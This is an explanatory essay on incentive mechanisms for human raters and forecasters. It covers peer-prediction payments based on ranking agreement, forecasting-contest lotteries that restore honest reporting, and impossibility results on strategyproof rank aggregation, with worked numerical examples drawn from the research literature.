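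If both raters always reverse their order, each factor is −1 and the product is 1, so they earn exactly as much as they would by being honest. Random labels don't prevent this, because each rater can still work out the honest ranking and reverse it. But reversing takes as much reading as honesty and pays no more, so it is mainly a danger if raters want to mislead the company. The company could detect it with a few golden questions.

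*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) instead punishes raters when they all give the same answer to a question with two possible answers. However, honest raters may also all agree when one answer is obviously better.

### Top lists and partial assignments

If the company wants only each rater's top K items, the score counts only pairs in which the rater and the peer each list one item and leave out the other. For two lists of K items chosen from M, the score equals M times the number of items in common, minus K². With ten answers and lists of three, the score is −9 for no items in common, 1 for one, 11 for two and 21 for three. Random lists have 0.9 items in common on average, so their average score is zero.

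Chen and colleagues prove the same threshold guarantee for these lists and for tiers such as "accept," "borderline" and "reject." The company must set the size of each tier in advance, so a rater who finds five acceptable answers must still name exactly three if the company asks for three.

Raters can't each rank thousands of answers, so the company can give each one a subset. It then picks a random peer for each rater and scores only the pairs that both ranked. The guarantee still holds if every pair in a rater's subset has some chance of also being in the peer's subset, and the rater doesn't know who the peer will be.

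Adding up the scores over all peers would break the threshold guarantee. In a three-item example from Chen and colleagues, a rater's signal is A, B, C. Alice compares only A and B, Bob only B and C, and Charlie only A and C. Alice and Charlie are accurate, while Bob answers at random.

The honest ranking disagrees with both Alice and Charlie if the true order is B, C, A or C, B, A. The misreport B, A, C disagrees with both only if the true order is C, A, B. With the same Mallows noise as in the table, the chance of disagreeing with all three peers is 7.1% for the honest ranking and 4.8% for the misreport. The honest ranking still has the higher average score, 0.86 compared with 0.19. But a rater who mainly wants to avoid the worst result would put A in the middle.

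The bubble-sort proof fails here because Charlie compares A with C but not B with C. Swapping A and B in his signals can therefore change his agreement with the rater about a third item. Scoring the rater against one random peer removes the problem, because the rater can't spread the risk over several peers, but it also makes the payment depend more on luck.

### Tests on simulated and real rankings

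Chen and colleagues simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items 600 times for each model. In the Thurstone version, the items' true values and the raters' errors both had a variance of 1. Two honest raters then agree on two thirds of the pairs of items, so an honest rater scores 3,480 on average out of a possible 10,440, while a rater who submits a random ranking averages zero. In both the Thurstone and Mallows simulations, honest raters were at least as likely to reach every score as a rater who alone submitted a random ranking. The honest ranking also did better than a partly shuffled version, a fixed ranking and a complete reversal.

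They also drew 25 rankings per trial from SUSHI, a dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The recorded rankings generally scored better than the alternatives, although not at every threshold. When the researchers made up to 45 random swaps of neighboring items in one person's ranking, the average payment fell as the number of swaps grew.

These tests are encouraging, but they don't cover the important case of someone with unusual tastes who knows which sushi is popular and might earn more by reporting the popular order. The fixed ranking was chosen independently of the data, so it wasn't the order most people would expect others to give. The people in the dataset also weren't paid this way, so the results show how the payment rule would score their rankings, not how it would change them.

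A payment should also respond to the quality of a rater's work. Chen and colleagues measured this as sensitivity, the rate at which the average score falls as a rater's signals become noisier, divided by the score's standard deviation. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau score had the highest sensitivity of the seven methods tested on Thurstone data and of the three tested on Mallows data.

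### Paying for a single comparison

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a bonus-penalty payment for raters who each compare only one pair of items. It uses three raters and three items. The first rater compares A with B, the second C with B, and the third C with A.

When the first rater says that A beats B, they gain 1 if the second says that C beats B and lose 1 if not. They also lose 1 if the third says that C beats A and gain 1 if not. The total is 2, 0 or −2. If the first rater says that B beats A, the gains and losses are swapped. The reasoning is that if A really is better than B, B is probably weak and loses to C, while A is probably strong and beats C.

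The guarantee requires the items to be alike beforehand and comparisons to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. Honesty is then an equilibrium. It pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same rule for turning signals into reports, except reversing every report, which pays the same. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that this payment is essentially the only one that works whenever the second rater is always more likely than the third to match the first.

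If raters ignore the answers and always pick the first one shown, the bonus and penalty cancel on average. They don't cancel if raters choose by alphabetical order, because the reply then depends on which items are in the pair. If all raters do this, the first rater earns 2 when the third item falls alphabetically between the two being compared, and 0 otherwise. Over random sets of three, this averages 0.67, the same as perfectly accurate honest raters would earn. The company therefore needs random labels here too.

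*Carrot and Stick* includes a test on 249 women from the SUSHI dataset. The researchers chose women of similar age and regional background who had spent at least five minutes on the task, to reduce differences in taste. They averaged each woman's payment over 100 random choices of items and peers. More than 75% of the women had a positive payment when the researchers used their recorded preferences, compared with about 50% when they replaced all the comparisons with random ones. Up to a quarter of this fairly uniform group would still have earned nothing or lost money by reporting their recorded preferences.

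Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that the payment can fail when tastes are polarized. Someone who values new features in a phone may gain by misreporting if both peers care mainly about price and reliability. The Kendall tau score has the same problem because it allows for some raters being noisier than others but not for raters having different tastes.

### Agreement about categories

The threshold guarantee is easier to achieve with rankings than with categories. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, studied raters who answer many similar questions by choosing a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe." They found that existing payments achieve the guarantee only under strong assumptions.

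One existing method rewards a rater for matching a peer on the same question and penalizes them when their answer matches the peer's answer to a different question. Always giving the popular answer then brings no gain on average. But if there are only two questions, giving the same answer to both always scores zero, while an honest rater sometimes gets the lowest score, −1. A rater who only needs to avoid −1 will therefore prefer giving the same answer twice to answering honestly.

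A simple fix is to turn the score into the chance of winning a single prize, as in the earlier urn experiment. However, the prize adds a lot of luck. For output agreement over 100 questions, it reduces sensitivity by a factor of ten.

Zhang and colleagues propose enforced agreement, which sets a quota for each category. If the quota is 50 "safe" answers out of 100 and a rater gives 60, the company changes ten of them to "unsafe" at random before counting agreements. Raters then gain nothing by giving the popular answer more often. With two categories, answering honestly gives a rater the best chance of reaching every threshold if a peer is more likely to give an answer when the rater's own signal supports it. The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more categories.

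In calculations based on a real dataset with two categories, enforced agreement was more sensitive than the other methods with this guarantee, except when the categories were almost equally common. A ranking has such quotas built in, because a rater can't put every item first. Chen and colleagues prove that their score for top-K lists is a rescaled version of enforced agreement.

### Length, fame and other shared cues

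Random labels hide an answer's name and position, but not its length or style. If all raters rank the answers from longest to shortest, they again agree perfectly without judging quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment works less well when raters can coordinate on such cues, and their proof that honesty pays best does not cover this case.

Raters can all settle on the same report without conspiring. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study raters who see a number but report only "high" or "low." Each number is the sum of a shared quality and the rater's own error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. If everyone says "high" for numbers above 0, nobody gains by deviating under output agreement. But if the cutoff is 0.1, a rater who sees 0.11 expects a peer to say "high" slightly less than half the time, so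 she says "low." As more raters do this, the cutoff rises to 0.13, then 0.16, until everyone says "low" regardless of what they see.

The same calculation applies to two answers of different lengths, if the number is how much better the shorter answer seems. Suppose raters choose the shorter answer only if it seems better by more than 0.1. A rater who finds it better by 0.11 then expects most peers to choose the longer answer, and so chooses it too. A slight shared preference for length can therefore grow until everyone always picks the longer answer. Honest comparison is still an equilibrium if length is unrelated to quality, but it is unstable.

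Fame causes a more direct problem, because if raters recognize an answer's author or the style of a well-known chatbot, the items are no longer alike before raters judge them. In the opening example, this is why a rater does better by naming the favorite even when the other raters are honest. Length has the same effect if raters believe that longer answers are usually better.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this weakness is general. A payment rule that uses only the raters' reports, and doesn't depend on knowing how their signals are distributed, has no way to distinguish the signal the company wants from any other. If raters earn more when they all report one signal than when they all report another, the better-paid signal can be the irrelevant cue and the other careful judgment. If judgment also takes effort,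 there is always a case in which all raters would be better off reporting the cue.

Raters won't necessarily choose the cue. Gao and colleagues describe several experimental studies in which people reported honestly and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

A company that knows the cue can try to correct for it. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a partial solution based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much two raters' reports still have in common after accounting for another variable, such as length. The company could also ask raters to compare only answers of similar length, but the raters might then coordinate on formatting or tone.

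Another solution is to check some reports against trusted evaluations. Gao and colleagues found that combining these checks with peer prediction can require more checking than the checks alone. In the previous section's example, careful reading costs 9 cents and adds 90 cents to the expected payment on a checked comparison, so checking 10% of comparisons is enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose the company also pays 10 cents for matching a peer on each unchecked comparison, while all the other raters simply pick the longer answer. If length is unrelated to quality, a rater who starts reading carefully loses an average of 5 cents on each unchecked comparison, and the company then has to check about 15% of comparisons.

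Peer prediction can work without any checks if the company only needs honesty to be one equilibrium. The company needs checks if it also wants to draw raters away from an easier equilibrium that they already share.

*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2017) arranges raters in a hierarchy, and a supervisor checks only the few at the top. Every other rater shares one task with the rater directly above, and their pay depends on matching that rater's answer. The supervisor's checks give the top raters a reason to be accurate, which gives the next level the same reason, and so on down. Accurate work is then the only equilibrium, and the supervisor's workload doesn't grow with the number of raters. But raters have to know their level in the hierarchy, and the tasks must have answers that someone can check, so the method suits factual errors better than matters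 of taste.

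## Rewarding reporters by their place among other reporters

A company can also score its raters against later outcomes, rank them, and give prizes only to those at the top. Many forecasting contests work this way. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% "superforecaster" status, and the website Kaggle ranks data scientists by how well their models predict. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer. But a contestant who wants to finish first no longer tries to maximize their expected score, so a proper score no longer guarantees honesty.

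### How honest forecasters lose

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 60% chance of happening. Whoever has the better quadratic score wins a prize, and a coin flip settles ties. If both report 60%, each wins half the time. If one reports 70% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The exaggeration lowers that forecaster's expected score by 0.01, but the score matters only for deciding who wins the prize.

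The other forecaster can respond with 71%, and the escalation ends only when both report 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, because the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen.

Adding events doesn't necessarily help. If the two reporters hold identical beliefs about 100 events, one can exaggerate on a single event and report honestly on the other 99, so that the single event decides the contest.

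The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win half the time, but only by reporting more than 90% or less than 10%.

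Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1, which makes even well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. Someone who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it, but not in the example above, because both reports are 100% whether the forecasters believe 60% or 90%.

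Raters who report an order instead of a probability can't exaggerate, but they may still have reason to misreport. Suppose three raters each think answer A has a 60% chance of proving better than B. The company draws the prizewinner at random from the raters who ranked the pair correctly, or from all three if nobody did. If all three put A first, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them puts B first while the other two put A first, that rater wins whenever B proves better, which is 40% of the time. With ten raters, someone who joins the other nine in putting A first has a 10% chance of winning, while someone who alone puts B first still has a 40% chance.

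### Exaggerating from behind and hedging from ahead

A contestant who is well ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and faces rivals who know nothing.

Suppose a reporter knows which outcome of each of ten independent events has a 90% chance, while her only rival reports 50% every time. If she reports 90% for the likelier outcomes, she wins when more than seven of them occur. If she reports only 70%, she wins when more than six occur. Counting a tie as half a win, this hedging raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%. It lowers her expected score but makes a very bad score less likely.

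Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to hedge in such contests persists however many events there are, contrary to a common belief that honesty is best in the long run. The benefit to the forecaster becomes tiny as events are added. With 50 events, honesty would lose her less than one contest in ten thousand. But the organizer could still receive forecasts that are 20 percentage points off on every event.

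They also find that two forecasters stay roughly honest if they are closely matched and each is unsure enough about the other's score. An extra point then raises each one's chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so maximizing that chance is close to maximizing the expected score. With more than two strong contestants, Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return, because each has to beat the best of the others.

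Kaggle's annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament provides some field evidence. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He modeled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that this submission had a 25% chance of finishing there, while his honest forecast would have had a 15% chance.

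Those figures come from 10,000 simulated contests, and the 25% is for two entries, not one. They show that a winner deliberately departed from his beliefs, but not how much he gained by it or how many others did the same.

In *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, Arfa and Femiano (2015) advise contestants to gamble on a few games and report that most of the top and bottom entrants did so. The contest used the logarithmic score at the time. A contestant who gives a team a 75% chance receives a penalty of 0.29 if it wins and 1.39 if it loses. Reporting 99% changes these penalties to 0.01 and 4.61. Gamblers therefore tend to finish near the top or bottom, and only those at the top win prizes.

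LaRock (2026) reports in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* that the contest had 3,485 entries in 2026. If Monroe and colleagues are right about large fields, contestants now have even more reason to gamble.

### A lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues restore the incentive for honesty with a four-step method that makes each reporter's chance of winning a linear function of their score.

1. Score every forecaster on an event, using a proper score between 0 and 1.
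2. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's score.
3. Divide the difference by n, the number of forecasters, and add 1/n. The result is the forecaster's chance of winning a lottery for that event.
4. Draw a winner for each event, and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Break ties at random.

In symbols,

chance of winning an event = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

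These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. In the first example, the forecaster who reports 70% while the other reports 60% has a 53.5% chance of winning the lottery if the event happens and a 43.5% chance if it doesn't. Exaggerating now lowers the forecaster's overall chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. The rater who puts B first, against two others who put A first, wins 27% of the time instead of 33%.

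Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced the subtraction in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, where they used it to set payments. Some methods of training AI systems likewise compare each answer's reward with a group average. Forecasters can't change the amount subtracted from their scores, because it depends only on the outcome and on other people's reports. Maximizing the chance of winning is therefore the same as maximizing the expected score.

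Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also produce valid chances of winning, but it would reward misreporting. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event is 90% likely. In the 2018 version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues calculate that one of them could raise their chance of winning from 50% to 50.9% by reporting 80%. This works because the total is smaller when the unlikely outcome occurs, so each point counts for more.

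With several events, an honest report gives a forecaster the highest chance of winning each lottery and gives every rival the lowest. Winning another lottery never lowers a forecaster's chance of the prize, so honesty also makes that chance as high as possible. The incentive doesn't depend on how forecasters feel about risk, since they either win the prize or don't.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must use some randomness to make the honest probabilities strictly best. A fixed number of yes-or-no events has finitely many combinations of outcomes, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Some pairs of different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one is just as likely to win by submitting the other.

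The lotteries also work when forecasters think their rivals know more than they do. Some earlier methods fail because they multiply a forecaster's score by a factor that depends on other people's reports. The score then counts for more when the event happens if those reports tend to be higher when it does. In one example, a forecaster who believes the event has an 80% chance does best by reporting 84.3%.

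### Related events

Honest reporting is the best strategy under this method only if forecasters regard the events as independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one event, or what others reported about it, would not change their beliefs about the rest.

Suppose two forecasters predict many events that will either all happen or all fail to happen, and both believe the chance is 80%. If both report 80%, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 100% instead and the events happen, that forecaster has a 52% chance of winning each lottery. With enough lotteries, that forecaster will almost certainly win the most, so exaggerating raises the chance of the prize from 50% to nearly 80%. A company that scores raters on which answers users like has a similar problem if one change in users' tastes would settle many comparisons at once. It should also treat each set of four answers as one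 event, with one lottery, because the six pairs in a ranking aren't independent.

A variant removes the assumption by picking one event at random and giving the prize to the winner of that event's lottery. Each report then affects a forecaster's chance of winning only through its own event, so honest reporting is best however the events are related. However, the variant never becomes reliable at picking the best forecaster. If one forecaster correctly reports 50% for a series of fair coin flips and another always reports 100%, the first wins only 62.5% of the time, no matter how many flips there are.

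### The cost in luck

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries and the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows. But it can take a very large number of events for that chance to get close to 1.

This is because nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning any one lottery. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and 99 others are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each lottery 2% of the time, and each of the others wins just under 1% of the time. Over 100 events, the perfect forecaster wins two lotteries on average, but the chance that at least one of the others wins four or more is over 80%.

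Frongillo and colleagues improved the original estimate of how many events are enough, and proposed an alternative rule that needs fewer events. This rule makes each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small number that the organizer chooses. Honest reporting is then only approximately best, but any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

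The table applies their formulas to the modest goal of choosing, with 95% probability, a winner whose expected score per event is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. A gap of 0.1 is the difference between a perfect forecaster and one who is off by 32 percentage points on every event.

| How the contest chooses a winner | Events sufficient for 100 forecasters | Events sufficient for 1,000 forecasters |
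|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Event lotteries, original estimate | 18 million | 2.3 billion |
| Event lotteries, improved estimate | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Chance proportional to e^(η × total score) | 170,000 | 210,000 |

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest may need far fewer events. Still, Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number needed for event lotteries must grow at least in proportion to n log n, while for the exponential method it grows only with log n. In the table, η is 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of beliefs. A forecaster must then lead a rival by 277 points to be twice as likely to win, and each event is worth at most one point.

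The exponential method can also handle some correlation between events. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) let each event depend strongly on a limited group of others, such as elections in the same state, and only slightly on the rest. The number of events their guarantee requires grows with the square of the group's size, so groups of ten require 100 times as many events as groups of one.

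All these methods need a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest can both make honesty strictly best and always favor the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score.

### Publishing a full ranking of forecasters

An organizer who wants to publish a full ranking can list forecasters by the number of lotteries they won. If every forecaster prefers a higher place to a lower one and regards the events as independent, honest reporting is still the best strategy, because winning another lottery can only move a forecaster up. More accurate forecasters win more lotteries on average, so the list approaches the true order of accuracy as the number of events grows.

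Getting the whole order right is harder than finding a good winner, because forecasters next to each other in the ranking may be almost equally accurate. Suppose 100 forecasters predict 10,000 events, and one is exactly right every time while another is always off by 10 percentage points. Each wins roughly 100 lotteries, but the better forecaster wins only about one more on average and finishes ahead about 53% of the time.

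The list would be nearly useless for the basketball contest. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has 67 games, so at least 375 of the 442 forecasters in the 2017 contest would have won no lottery and tied for last place. Ranking them by score would have separated them but brought back the incentive to gamble. That incentive could also return if the organizer published the scores next to the lottery results and employers or other contestants paid more attention to the scores.

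## Rankers who want to move the combined ranking

Reporters who receive no score can still have a reason to misreport if they care how others use their rankings. Labelers may hope to steer the model a company trains on their judgments, and contestants may have to rank their own rivals. In the simplest case, a company combines several voters' rankings into one, and each voter wants the result to match their own ranking as closely as possible.

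### Burying a rival under the Borda count

The Borda count gives each item one point for every item ranked below it, then orders the items by total points. Suppose two voters honestly rank four answers A, B, C, D and a third honestly ranks them B, A, C, D.

| Reports | A | B | C | D | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| The third voter reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | B, A, C, D |
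| The other two also respond with A, C, D, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | A and C tie for first, B and D tie for third |

The third voter makes the combined ranking match their true ranking exactly by moving A from second place to last. If the other two voters respond by moving B to the bottom, everyone is worse off. C ties for first although all three voters rank it third, and D, which everyone ranks last, ties with B.

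Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah quote a classic answer to this objection, usually credited to Borda, that the scheme is "intended only for honest men."

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule chooses a single winner from ranked ballots and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the items that can win. The theorem applies when voters may submit any ranking, the rule doesn't use chance, and at least three items can each win under some combination of ballots.

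With only two possible winners, majority vote is strategyproof. With three, two voters can't share power, as the following argument shows. The second voter's menu is the set of items that the second voter could make win, given the first voter's report. If nobody can gain by misreporting, the winner is always the second voter's favorite item on the menu.

1. The first voter's top item is always on the menu. Since that item can win, there is some report by the second voter against which the first voter can make it win. Against that report, an honest first voter must get it.
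2. The menu depends only on the first voter's top item. Suppose two reports with A on top led to different menus, and only one menu included C. A second voter who ranks C first and A second would get C under one report and A under the other. A first voter whose honest report led to C would switch to the other report.
3. The menu can't contain exactly two items. Suppose it contains A and B when the first voter puts A on top. If the first voter ranks A, C, B and the second ranks C, B, A, then B wins. The first voter could instead put C on top, which would add C to the menu and make it win, and the first voter prefers C to B.
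4. The menu therefore contains either one item or all three, and its size can't depend on the first voter's report. Suppose that putting A on top leaves only A, while putting B on top leaves all three. If the first voter ranks B, A, C and the second ranks C first, C wins. The first voter would do better by putting A on top.

The dictator is the first voter if the menu always has one item, and the second voter if it always has three. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives a computer-checked proof that instead derives the theorem from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship can combine rankings of three or more items while respecting unanimous preferences and ordering each pair solely by how voters order that pair.

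The argument assumes that voters can hold any ranking. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe an exception called single-peaked preferences. Suppose the answers run from blunt to polite, and each voter has a favorite and likes answers less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, choosing the median of their favorites is strategyproof. A voter whose favorite is blunter than the median can move the median only by claiming a favorite that is more polite than it, which moves the median further from their real favorite. But the company can't make voters' preferences fit this pattern, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting the ballots that don't fit would just force some voters to misreport.

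### Could a full ranking do better?

A rule that outputs a full ranking had some chance of avoiding the conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways. If voters want the output to be close to their own ranking in Kendall tau distance, that ranking determines how much they like each of the 24 outputs. Voters can therefore have only 24 patterns of preference over the outputs, far fewer than the theorem assumes.

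With three items, this restriction is enough. The Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the ballots, is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably. But Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, proved that the restriction is mostly not enough with four items. They considered rules that don't use chance and are both anonymous, meaning they treat all voters alike, and unanimous, meaning they put A above B whenever every voter does.

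| Items | Voters | Can an anonymous, unanimous rule be strategyproof? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Any number | Yes |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | Yes |
| 4 | Any multiple of 4 | No |
| 5 or more | Any even number | No |
| 5 or more | Any odd number from 3 up | No, if the rule must also put A above B whenever all voters but one do |

The paper's abstract states the result for four or more items without restricting the number of voters, which is broader than the theorem. The three voters in the Borda example could use a strategyproof rule. Eberl and Lederer know such a rule exists because a computer search found no contradiction, but the rule may not be a good way to combine rankings.

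#### A proof by computer

For a fixed number of items and voters, there are finitely many combinations of ballots. Two voters ranking five items can submit 14,400 combinations, and the rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Eberl and Lederer wrote the requirements as a logical formula, with a true-or-false variable for each output the rule might assign to each combination. They then used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any choice of values makes a formula true. The formula for five items and two voters has 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that no choice of values makes it true. They got the same result for four items and four voters.

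Two arguments extend these cases to larger ones. If a suitable rule existed for six items, the company could use it for five by adding a dummy item at the bottom of every ballot and deleting it from the output. If a suitable rule existed for 20 voters, two voters could use it by submitting ten copies of each ballot. A voter who misreports would then change ten copies, but changing any one copy can't bring the output closer to that voter's true ranking, so changing all ten can't either.

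Eberl and Lederer's shortest readable proof for five items and two voters is more than 20 pages long and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. They therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

#### Five voters and the Kemeny rule

One of their examples shows how a voter can manipulate the Kemeny rule. The table gives each ballot's distance from two possible outputs.

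| Honest ballot | Distance from D, A, B, C | Distance from C, D, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 4 |
| C, D, A, B | 3 | 0 |
| D, B, A, C | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 3 |
| A, D, C, B | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

With honest ballots, the Kemeny rule chooses D, A, B, C. The fourth voter, whose true ranking is B, C, D, A, would prefer C, D, A, B, which disagrees with that ranking on one fewer pair. If this voter reports C, B, D, A instead, the total number of pairwise disagreements with the ballots becomes 14 for D, A, B, C and 13 for C, D, A, B, so the rule can choose the ranking the voter prefers.

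The misreport works by changing which majorities conflict. In the honest ballots, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to two. No ranking can follow all four majorities, and the Kemeny ranking goes against the one for C over D. The fourth voter also prefers C to D. By swapping B and C on their ballot, they give up a pair that the honest combined ranking ordered as they prefer, but they create a different conflict that the Kemeny rule can resolve in their favor.

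The example also depends on how the rule breaks ties. After the misreport, the rankings A, C, D, B and D, A, C, B also have a total distance of 13, and both are further from the fourth voter's true ranking than the honest output was. The voter gains only if the tie-break favors rankings that start with C. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the items can't prevent the manipulation, because the items in the example can be renamed to suit that order.

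#### Following the majority

Eberl and Lederer also show that strategyproofness conflicts with majority consistency. A majority-consistent rule must output the majority's order whenever the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking. For four or more items, no such rule is strategyproof with nine voters, or with any larger number except possibly 10, 12, 14 and 16. For exactly four items, a computer proof extends this result to every number of voters from three up. Any strategyproof rule for the three voters in the Borda example must therefore sometimes fail to output the majority's order when one exists.

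The proof for nine voters is short enough to check by hand. It uses two sets of ballots that differ only in the third voter's ranking. Each set contains a majority cycle, so majority consistency doesn't determine either output directly. For each set, Eberl and Lederer find five ways of changing one voter's ballot that remove the cycle and make the output known. Strategyproofness then limits how far the original output can be from each of those five voters' rankings, and only one output satisfies all five limits. In one set, the third voter honestly reports D, B, A, C, and the output is A, D, C, B, at distance 3 from that honest ranking. If the voter instead reports D, B, C, A, the output becomes D, C, B, A, at distance 2 from the honest ranking.

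#### How much a voter can gain

A manipulable rule might still be acceptable if misreporting never gained a voter much. Eberl and Lederer measure the gain with the incentive ratio, the factor by which a misreport can increase the number of pairs that the output and the voter's true ranking put in the same order. The number of pairs rises from five to six in the Borda example, a ratio of 1.2, and from two to three in the Kemeny example, a ratio of 1.5.

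The worst cases are much larger. An extended version of *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives these limits for m items.

| Rule | Largest possible ratio | With 4 items | With 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count and other rules that award points by position | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Kemeny rule | Between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 2 to 6 | 35 to 45 |
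| Squared Kemeny rule, which minimizes the total of squared distances | m(m − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 2 | 8 |

Lederer establishes the lower limit for the Kemeny rule with an example in which a voter ranks ten items. If the voter reports honestly, the combined ranking agrees with the voter's true ranking on only one of 45 pairs. The voter can raise the agreement to 35 pairs by swapping two neighboring items on the ballot. The example uses as many ballots as necessary and nearly ties two very different rankings, so it shows that such a gain is possible but not that it is typical.

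The unlimited ratio for the Borda count can also mislead, because even a small gain can make it infinite. A voter who agrees with the output on no pairs can sometimes gain one, and going from zero pairs to one is enough. This can't happen under the Kemeny rule, because a voter whose ranking is the exact reverse of the output already opposes it as strongly as any ballot can.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders items by the worst place any voter gives them. Lederer proves that no unanimous rule can have a lower ratio if it sorts items by a score based on how often each one appears in each place. But Minimal Compromise achieves its low ratio partly by ignoring most of the votes. With many voters, each item will probably come last in someone's ranking, and the tie-break will then decide the whole order. The third voter in the Borda example can also still gain by misreporting. If ties are broken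 alphabetically, reporting B, C, A, D changes the output from A, B, C, D to the voter's true ranking.

### Weaker guarantees

The Kemeny rule satisfies a weaker condition called betweenness strategyproofness, which Bossert and Sprumont introduced in 2014. A ranking lies between two others if it preserves the order of every pair on which they agree. Under this condition, no misreport can change the output to one that lies between the voter's true ranking and the honest output. To improve the result under the Kemeny rule, a voter must therefore give up at least one pair that the honest output ordered as the voter does, as the fourth voter did with B and C. The Borda count fails the condition, because the third voter in the opening example gained a pair and gave up none.

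Whether this protection matters depends on what voters care about. A voter who values all pairs equally will give up one pair to gain two, but a voter who mostly cares about keeping B above C may not be willing to give up that pair.

The company could also treat raters differently from one another. Athanasoglou and colleagues designed non-dictatorial rules for full rankings that are unanimous and strategyproof, though not anonymous. No single-winner rule can be all three when three or more items can win, so asking for a full ranking slightly widens the choice of strategyproof rules. But this helps little if the company has no reason to favor one rater over another.

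### Letting chance decide

Both impossibility theorems apply only to rules that don't use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes two simple strategyproof lotteries. In the first, often called random dictatorship, the organizer draws one ballot and chooses its top item. In the second, the organizer draws two items and uses all the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. If a voter reverses a pair on their ballot, the result changes only when the organizer draws that pair and the reversal swings the vote, and then the item the voter likes less wins.

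In the Borda example, if a ballot is drawn, A wins with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If a pair is drawn, A wins with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. C wins when the pair is C and D, even though every voter prefers A to C.

A scheme is strategyproof here if honesty gives a voter the best expected result for any values consistent with the voter's ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes of two kinds, those in which only one voter's ballot counts and those in which only two items can win. He called his own examples of such lotteries "unattractive." If there are at least three items and the scheme must never choose an item that everyone ranks below the same other item, only lotteries over dictators remain, in which the top choice of a randomly drawn voter wins.

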